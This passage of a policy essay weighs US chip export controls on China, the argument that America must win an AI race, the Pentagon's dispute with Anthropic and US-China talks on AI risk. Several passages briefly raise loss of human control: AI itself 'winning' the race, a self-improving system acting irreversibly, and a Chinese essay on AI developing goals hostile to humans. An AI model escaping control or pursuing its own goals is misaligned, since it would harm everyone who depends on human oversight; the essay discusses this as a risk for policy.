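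The case for selling starts from the same shortage. Chinese companies that cannot buy from Nvidia will buy from Huawei, which can spend the money on developing better chips. Their programmers will also learn to write for Huawei's chips instead of Nvidia's, and may never switch back. Semafor's *Debatable* (2025) reported that the White House made a similar argument, saying that withholding the H20 could help China leapfrog the United States. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, called giving up the market "a disservice to our country". He said in October 2025 that Nvidia's share of China's market for advanced chips had fallen from 95 percent to zero.

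This argument depends on Beijing letting Chinese companies keep buying American chips, and the evidence is against that. Tang and Tran of the Institute for Security and Technology concluded in *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) that H200 sales would help Chinese firms train leading models in the short term without changing China's effort to replace American chips. On that view, the United States would give up some of its lead and do little to keep Chinese firms as customers. The sellers' complaint about cost is fairer, though Nvidia became the world's most valuable company while it was losing sales in China.

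Supporters and opponents of the export controls both cite DeepSeek as evidence. Opponents say the restrictions forced its engineers to be clever, and there is some truth to this. The engineers set aside 20 of the 132 processing units on each H800 to manage traffic between chips, and designed V3 to need less of that traffic, partly because of the H800's slower links. But American companies can copy a published method and run it on more chips, and DeepSeek would presumably have preferred faster links.

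DeepSeek is also a poor test of the present controls. The H800 was legal until October 2023 and did arithmetic as fast as the H100, so V3 mostly shows that the first rule had a large loophole. Liang's complaint is better evidence, because he described what held his company back after officials had closed the loophole. On balance, DeepSeek is modest evidence for chip controls and strong evidence against expecting them to work within a year or two.

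### What the sales came to

Matthews ended by predicting that the H20 decision would later look like the moment China began to catch up. That depended on the chips reaching China, and few did. Nvidia sold $4.6 billion of H20s in the quarter when the April restriction began, but only about $50 million in the quarter that ended in October 2025. Sales were allowed again by then, but Chinese regulators had told companies not to buy the chips.

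H200 sales also started slowly. Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official in charge of export controls, told Congress in July 2026 that there had been "minimal exports", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports that Kessler pressed his staff to approve sales faster, so American caution does not explain the slow start well. In August China let in the first deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reported that each company could buy up to 100,000 chips under its American licence but had to keep most of them outside the mainland.

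Nvidia then sold $2.4 billion of H200s to China in one quarter and stopped selling them there in November, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). At roughly $30,000 each, that would be about 80,000 chips. Together, they can do about 40 percent as much arithmetic as the 1.3 million H20s that worried IFP in 2025. That helps one or two companies, but the chips came too late to explain much about the Chinese models of 2026, which still trail the best American ones by more than half a year.

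The prediction has not come true, mostly because Beijing refused to buy, which Matthews did not foresee. He was right that the July decision would weaken the controls, since Trump allowed a far stronger chip five months later. He was also right to worry about smuggling. In March 2026 the Justice Department charged three people with conspiring to send $2.5 billion of AI chips to China, more than Nvidia's legal trade in H200s in its best quarter. AsiaOne's *Huang exit and US scrutiny imperil $3.9b in Chinese AI projects* (2026) reported that a Reuters review in November found over $3 billion of Chinese computing projects designed around restricted Nvidia chips.

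Renting chips may matter even more. Every leading Chinese model shows signs of training on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which are a generation newer than the H200 and were never legal to sell to China, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). Some of that training may have taken place in data centres in other countries, where Chinese companies could use the chips over the internet without importing them. The new rule of November 2026 targets this remote use by requiring a licence for chips in any data centre that provides "significant" compute to Chinese-owned companies. It also requires a licence for most exports to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

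American policy is now closer to what Matthews wanted than at any time since he wrote. One of the bills attached to the defence package would also ban Blackwell sales to China for at least 18 months. Analysts quoted by Ng (2026), in *Would Jensen Huang’s fall dent China’s AI ambitions?*, expect tighter controls to hurt Chinese AI companies in the short term and speed up Chinese chip development. The value of the controls therefore depends on whether the most important advances in AI come before China can make good chips in large numbers. If they do, a few years' delay could be decisive, but otherwise the United States may have helped to create the competitor it was trying to hold back.

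## Must America win? Sigal Samuel's case against the race argument

Export controls can slow China down, but they don't settle how fast the United States should go. Sigal Samuel took up that question in March 2023 in *The case for slowing down AI*. Microsoft had launched a version of Bing with a chatbot the month before, and at a press meeting Samuel asked its executives whether America should slow down. They told her it could not risk it, because it was in a two-horse race with China. One of them said he did not believe "for a moment" that Chinese institutions would slow down simply because Americans had decided to.

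### The 2023 article

Helen Toner, a director at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), told Samuel that in a race all that matters is who is "a nose ahead" at the finish line. She thought AI was more like electricity. Hardly anyone asks which country got electricity first, because the benefits went to whoever put it to use. On this view, how each country uses its models, and under what rules, matters more than who has the best one in a given month.

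Samuel also doubted that China was rushing ahead without rules. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist who studies Chinese AI, told her that China might go more slowly than America because its government wants technology it can control. A chatbot that might say anything about politics is a problem for the Communist Party. Ding was right about that concern, and DeepSeek's app refuses to discuss Tiananmen. But he has so far been wrong about the pace, since Chinese models have mostly stayed within a year of the best American ones.

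Samuel drew on Katja Grace, the lead researcher at AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, for several examples of countries giving up a useful technology. One is human cloning, which hardly any country pursues, although no treaty made them all stop. But governments don't fear a rival's cloning as a military threat, so the comparison with AI is weak.

Samuel's story about the physicist Leo Szilard is a closer parallel. In the late 1930s Szilard persuaded some colleagues to keep their work on nuclear fission secret, then helped start the American bomb programme because he feared a German one. Germany never came close to building a bomb. Szilard could not have known that, and people who want to race China today can fairly say they are in his position.

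The article ends with a proposal from Ajeya Cotra, then an analyst at Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving. Suppose that AI able to do all scientific and industrial work is 20 years away. Progress could come in one jump over the next two years. It could stop for 18 years and then jump, perhaps further, because chips would have kept improving. Or it could come gradually over the whole period, which Cotra preferred. She compared this to flattening the curve of an epidemic, where spreading infections over more weeks keeps hospitals from being overwhelmed. Schools, courts and employers also need time to adapt.

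Cotra's ideal was to stop making AI more powerful for five to ten years, make a small advance, and then stop again. America could not do that alone and stay ahead, since its lead over China is well under a year. The proposal therefore depends on China agreeing to something similar.

### What a slower pace would cost

Samuel's main reply to the Microsoft executive holds even if China never agrees. It comes from Grace, who had worked through the objections in AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI*. A country that works on safety makes its rival safer too, because the rival can copy the results. Grace argued that if the technology is dangerous enough, "your victory without safety is worse than your opponent's victory with safety". In another essay, Grace (2023) pointed out that the AI itself might win this race, whereas a normal arms race is won by one of the countries.

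Whether this works depends on numbers nobody knows, but invented ones can show what the disagreement is about. In this example, a future in which America comes first and keeps control of its AI is worth 1, one in which China does the same is worth *v*, and a disaster in which people lose control is worth 0. If racing gives America an 80 percent chance of coming first, with a 30 percent chance of disaster whoever wins, then racing is worth 0.7 × (0.8 + 0.2*v*). The table compares racing with three slower policies.

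| Policy | Chance America comes first | Chance of disaster | Better than racing if *v* is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long slowdown, much safer AI | 50% | 10% | 0.35 |
| Long slowdown, slightly safer AI | 50% | 25% | 0.79 |
| Modest safety rules | 79% | 29% | Better even at 0 |

People who want to race can reply that *v* is close to zero. An authoritarian state with a lasting lead in AI could watch all its citizens all the time and might never fall, and other countries might have to obey it. Someone who considers that as bad as losing control of AI should reject both long slowdowns. Samuel takes the danger seriously and calls China's abuses "real and horrific", so she cannot dismiss this reply. Her case therefore depends on the risk of disaster being high and on extra time reducing it a good deal.

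Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who wants to protect America's lead through chip controls, repeated in September 2026 that a Chinese lead would be a grave danger. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that America cannot simply stop while China continues, but objects that Amodei mostly asserts the danger, without showing how a small advantage in models would become military domination when factories, energy and alliances also count. Bauschard also questions the assumption that the United States would still control AI powerful enough to outweigh all of those. Such power would make losing the race worse, but it would also make winning more dangerous.

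Modest rules are much easier to defend. In Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, the blogger Scott Alexander accepts for the sake of argument that there is a race and that America should win it. He then estimates the cost of the safety laws under discussion in 2025, which mostly require the largest companies to publish a safety policy, test whether their models could help someone attack infrastructure or make biological weapons, and report the results. He puts the testing at about $25 million for a model that costs at least $25 billion to train, or 0.1 percent of the total. People at AI companies told him that delay and complexity would bring the cost closer to 1 percent, and he adds another 1 percent for later laws.

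Alexander thinks America has ten times China's compute, so a 2 percent cost would leave it with 9.8 times. He treats a tenfold advantage as a lead of one to two years, so the delay would be three to six days. Other estimates of the advantage are closer to fivefold, which hardly changes the result. Chip sales matter far more. He cites IFP calculations that selling China some of Nvidia's best-value chips could cut America's advantage in newly added compute from at least tenfold to about twofold. By the same conversion, that would shorten the lead by eight to seventeen months. He points out that David Sacks, Trump's adviser, opposed safety rules and also worked to loosen the chip controls.

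Alexander's estimate is a good answer to the claim that safety testing will hand victory to China, but it doesn't support a halt of five or ten years. Samuel uses "slowing down" to refer to both safety testing and a long halt.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

Samuel returned to the subject in Vox on 4 March 2026 with a different objection, asking whether the American government could be trusted with the most powerful AI.

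Anthropic had a $200 million contract with the Pentagon. A dispute began after American forces used Claude in a raid in Venezuela in January. Anthropic insisted that the military not use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or in weapons that fire without human control. The Pentagon threatened either to force the company to give it unrestricted use or to declare it a "supply chain risk". The government had previously used that label only for foreign companies such as Huawei, and it would make other military suppliers stop using Claude in their work for the Pentagon. Anthropic refused, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth applied the label.

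OpenAI signed its own deal with the Pentagon within hours. Fortune (2026) reported that its chief executive, Sam Altman, had publicly backed Anthropic earlier the same day and said that OpenAI had the same limits. Samuel found an important difference, which was that OpenAI had agreed to let the military use its models for "all lawful purposes". American law allows the government to buy records of people's locations, browsing and card payments from private companies. Officials could once do little with so much data, but AI can combine it into a detailed picture of almost anyone's life. Most people would call that mass surveillance, even though it is legal. OpenAI later said it would add protections to the contract.

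Samuel had spent years reporting on China's surveillance of the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority. The Pentagon's threats reminded her of military-civil fusion, the Chinese policy of making private companies share their technology with the armed forces. Ding agreed and told her that the threats "copy the worst aspects" of the policy. He also thought they would backfire, because a government can take a company's technology by force, but companies that distrust it will be less willing to work with it later.

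Samuel argues that the case for racing depends on American dominance leaving people much freer than Chinese dominance would. She questions the point of winning if the American government builds a surveillance state of its own.

The comparison with China is fair for the Pentagon's first threat, which was to take unrestricted use of Claude by force. Hegseth carried out the second threat, which is closer to a customer boycotting a supplier and pressing others to do the same. Samuel herself wrote that "America is not the same as China", because Anthropic could criticise the government openly and planned to sue it.

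Anthropic did sue, with mixed results. Kelley (2026), in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*, reported that in August a federal judge in California called the label "unlawful retaliation". But the Pentagon had also used a second legal rule, and in September an appeals court in Washington upheld that version two to one. Huamani (2026), in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, reported that the Pentagon can therefore go on removing Claude from its systems. The majority thought officials "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might alter Claude so that it would not do military work. That is the best defence of the Pentagon's position, since no army wants a supplier that can switch off its equipment over a disagreement, but the same fear would also have been a good reason simply to buy from another company.

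### Racing, or racing under Trump?

The lawsuits strengthen Samuel's concession. A company fought the military in two courts and won in one of them, which she called unthinkable in China. The Pentagon has refused to rule out mass surveillance with AI, but that is less serious than carrying it out. America could become a good deal less free and still be much freer than China. A victory for a less free America is worth less, so the table's *v*, which is a fraction of that worth, rises, but it reaches 1 only if the two governments are equally bad.

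She also wrote that racing was always dangerous and is "even more dangerous" under the Trump administration. Someone who wants to race could answer that Trump's term ends in January 2029, while a lead in AI might last for decades. That answer holds only if the decisive systems arrive after he leaves office. Many people in the industry expect them sooner, so they have to judge the current government. Those who expect them in 2040 cannot know what sort of government they would be helping, which is a reason to care about laws that bind every president.

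Supporters of racing might also reply that Congress could forbid agencies to buy Americans' personal data without a warrant while the companies carry on at full speed. Samuel would presumably welcome the law, and it would remove much of her 2026 objection. It would not address her 2023 objection that nobody knows how to make very powerful AI safe. So the 2026 article undermines the claim that an American victory would protect freedom, but the case against racing under any government still rests on the 2023 article.

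### Whether there is anything to win

Toner's point about the finish line has become common. Foreign Affairs' *The Myth of the AI Race* denies that either country can achieve true dominance, and Chang Che argues in The New Yorker's *There Is No A.I. “Race”* that the first to innovate rarely wins.

In *The AI Race Isn't Real*, the law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026) give the most detailed version. They argue that knowledge about AI spreads so fast that a leader who speeds up also pulls its rivals along. Anthropic, for instance, says that three Chinese companies used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect answers from its models in more than 16 million exchanges. Arbel and Tokson think the only lasting way to win a military race would be to cripple the other country for good, by conquest or a threat of annihilation. If American officials have that in mind, they should say so, and China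 might attack first if it believed them.

The main exception would be AI that improves itself. Suppose such a system doubles in ability every month, and a rival starts the same process eight months later. The leader is then 256 times as capable as the rival, and stays that far ahead as long as both keep doubling every month. If each doubling takes longer than the one before, the gap closes. Arbel and Tokson expect it to close, because technologies usually run into diminishing returns and because the supply of chips and electricity would soon limit progress. They may be right, but the race argument does not depend on a permanent lead. A few months at 256 times a rival's ability could be long enough to do something irreversible. Toner's comparison with electricity is least convincing here, because power stations cannot improve themselves.

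The race argument also assumes that China will build such a system if America does not. In Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI “race”?* (2026), Kyle Chan, a China specialist there, says that China's leaders are "AI-pilled but not AGI-pilled". He means that they want AI in factories, hospitals and government offices, and care much less about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match the full range of human abilities. The government's main AI plan does not mention AGI or superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. Beijing has also not pooled the country's compute, as a national project to build AGI would require, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*.

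Some Chinese companies are more ambitious than their government. jacquesthibs (2026), in *Trump on superintelligence*, notes that the developer Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training". jacquesthibs also has the impression that Chinese companies now believe in AGI but not in superintelligence. If so, they are probably not racing towards superintelligence, but they also have less reason to want a treaty against it.

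### Who promoted the race argument

Transformer traces the companies' use of the argument to 2017, when Altman told American intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in government funding to keep up. One official later concluded this was a sales pitch. The next year Mark Zuckerberg, testifying to the Senate about Facebook's misuse of personal data, warned that limits on technologies such as facial recognition would leave America behind China.

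In 2024 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website against SB 1047, a California bill that would have required safety tests for powerful models. The site warned that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". OpenAI's 2025 comments on Trump's AI Action Plan mention China more than 30 times and in every proposal, including one to relax copyright limits on training data. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, described the tactic to the publication Transformer: "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done."

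This is good evidence that companies find the argument useful, and a reason to check their claims about China with someone who has no financial stake in the answer. But the argument may still be true, because a company can profit from an accurate warning.

The companies had help in spreading the idea. CSET and the think tank RAND, which both had funding from Open Philanthropy, helped shape the Biden administration's thinking on China and chips. Open Philanthropy, which has since changed its name, is Transformer's main funder, as the article discloses, and now employs Dylan Matthews. People worried about dangerous AI thus helped persuade Washington that America had to win the race. Samuel shares their worry but disagrees with some of them about policy, having written in 2023 that chip controls might make diplomacy with China harder.

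### Talking to China

In March 2026 Samuel wrote that experts had once urged Americans who care about AI safety to work with their Chinese counterparts, but that "it's rarer to hear that option floated these days". A dozen Nobel laureates had backed a call for international limits on AI, but no agreement had followed. She put some hope in workers instead. More than 900 employees of OpenAI and Google had signed a letter urging their companies to refuse the same uses of AI that Anthropic had refused.

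Her remark was out of date within six months. In September the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies committed to slowing down. Experts assess these commitments in the Atlantic Council's *What the proposed AI slowdown means for the US, China, and humanity* (2026). The objection Samuel had heard from Microsoft came back at once. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, sided with Trump against the plan. Thompson (2026), in *How China Thinks About AI*, reports often hearing a gloomier version from people who want to slow down, many of whom added that they were not experts on China. They said that America can't slow down unless China does, and that China won't.

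Later that month Trump and China's leader, Xi Jinping, agreed to hold regular talks on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for handling serious incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, pointed out that nobody had said what would count as an incident. A week later, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026), Trump rejected such calls and announced a voluntary accord with six American companies. He met Xi again on 19 November and said the next day that they had agreed on "joint guardrails". His Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, added that both sides wanted humans to stay involved in military decisions. China's short account of the meeting adds little detail.

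Three days before that meeting, *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay warning that AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations during an "intelligence explosion" and could threaten human survival. According to jacquesthibs, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called it the strongest language on the subject in such an authoritative outlet. The essay may reflect only the journal's view, and it does not call for slowing down.

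All this makes the Microsoft executive's confidence look less justified than it did in 2023, but neither government has offered to slow down. Gewirtz and Sheehan (2026), in *How to Make the U.S.-China AI Race Less Dangerous*, think neither is ready to, but that the two have plenty to discuss. Grace argued that if only fear of China stops America from slowing down, China can get a joint slowdown just by proposing one. But Trump opposes slowing down at all, which suggests that fear of China is not the only obstacle.

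A joint slowdown would also need a way to catch cheating. Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 473* that RAND recommends America keep its advantage while developing technology to verify possible agreements. Alexander points out that the location checks meant to expose chip smugglers could also help monitor a pause. But China would have to accept such checks on its own chips, and in 2025 its officials summoned Nvidia to ask whether the H20 contained a remote shut-off.
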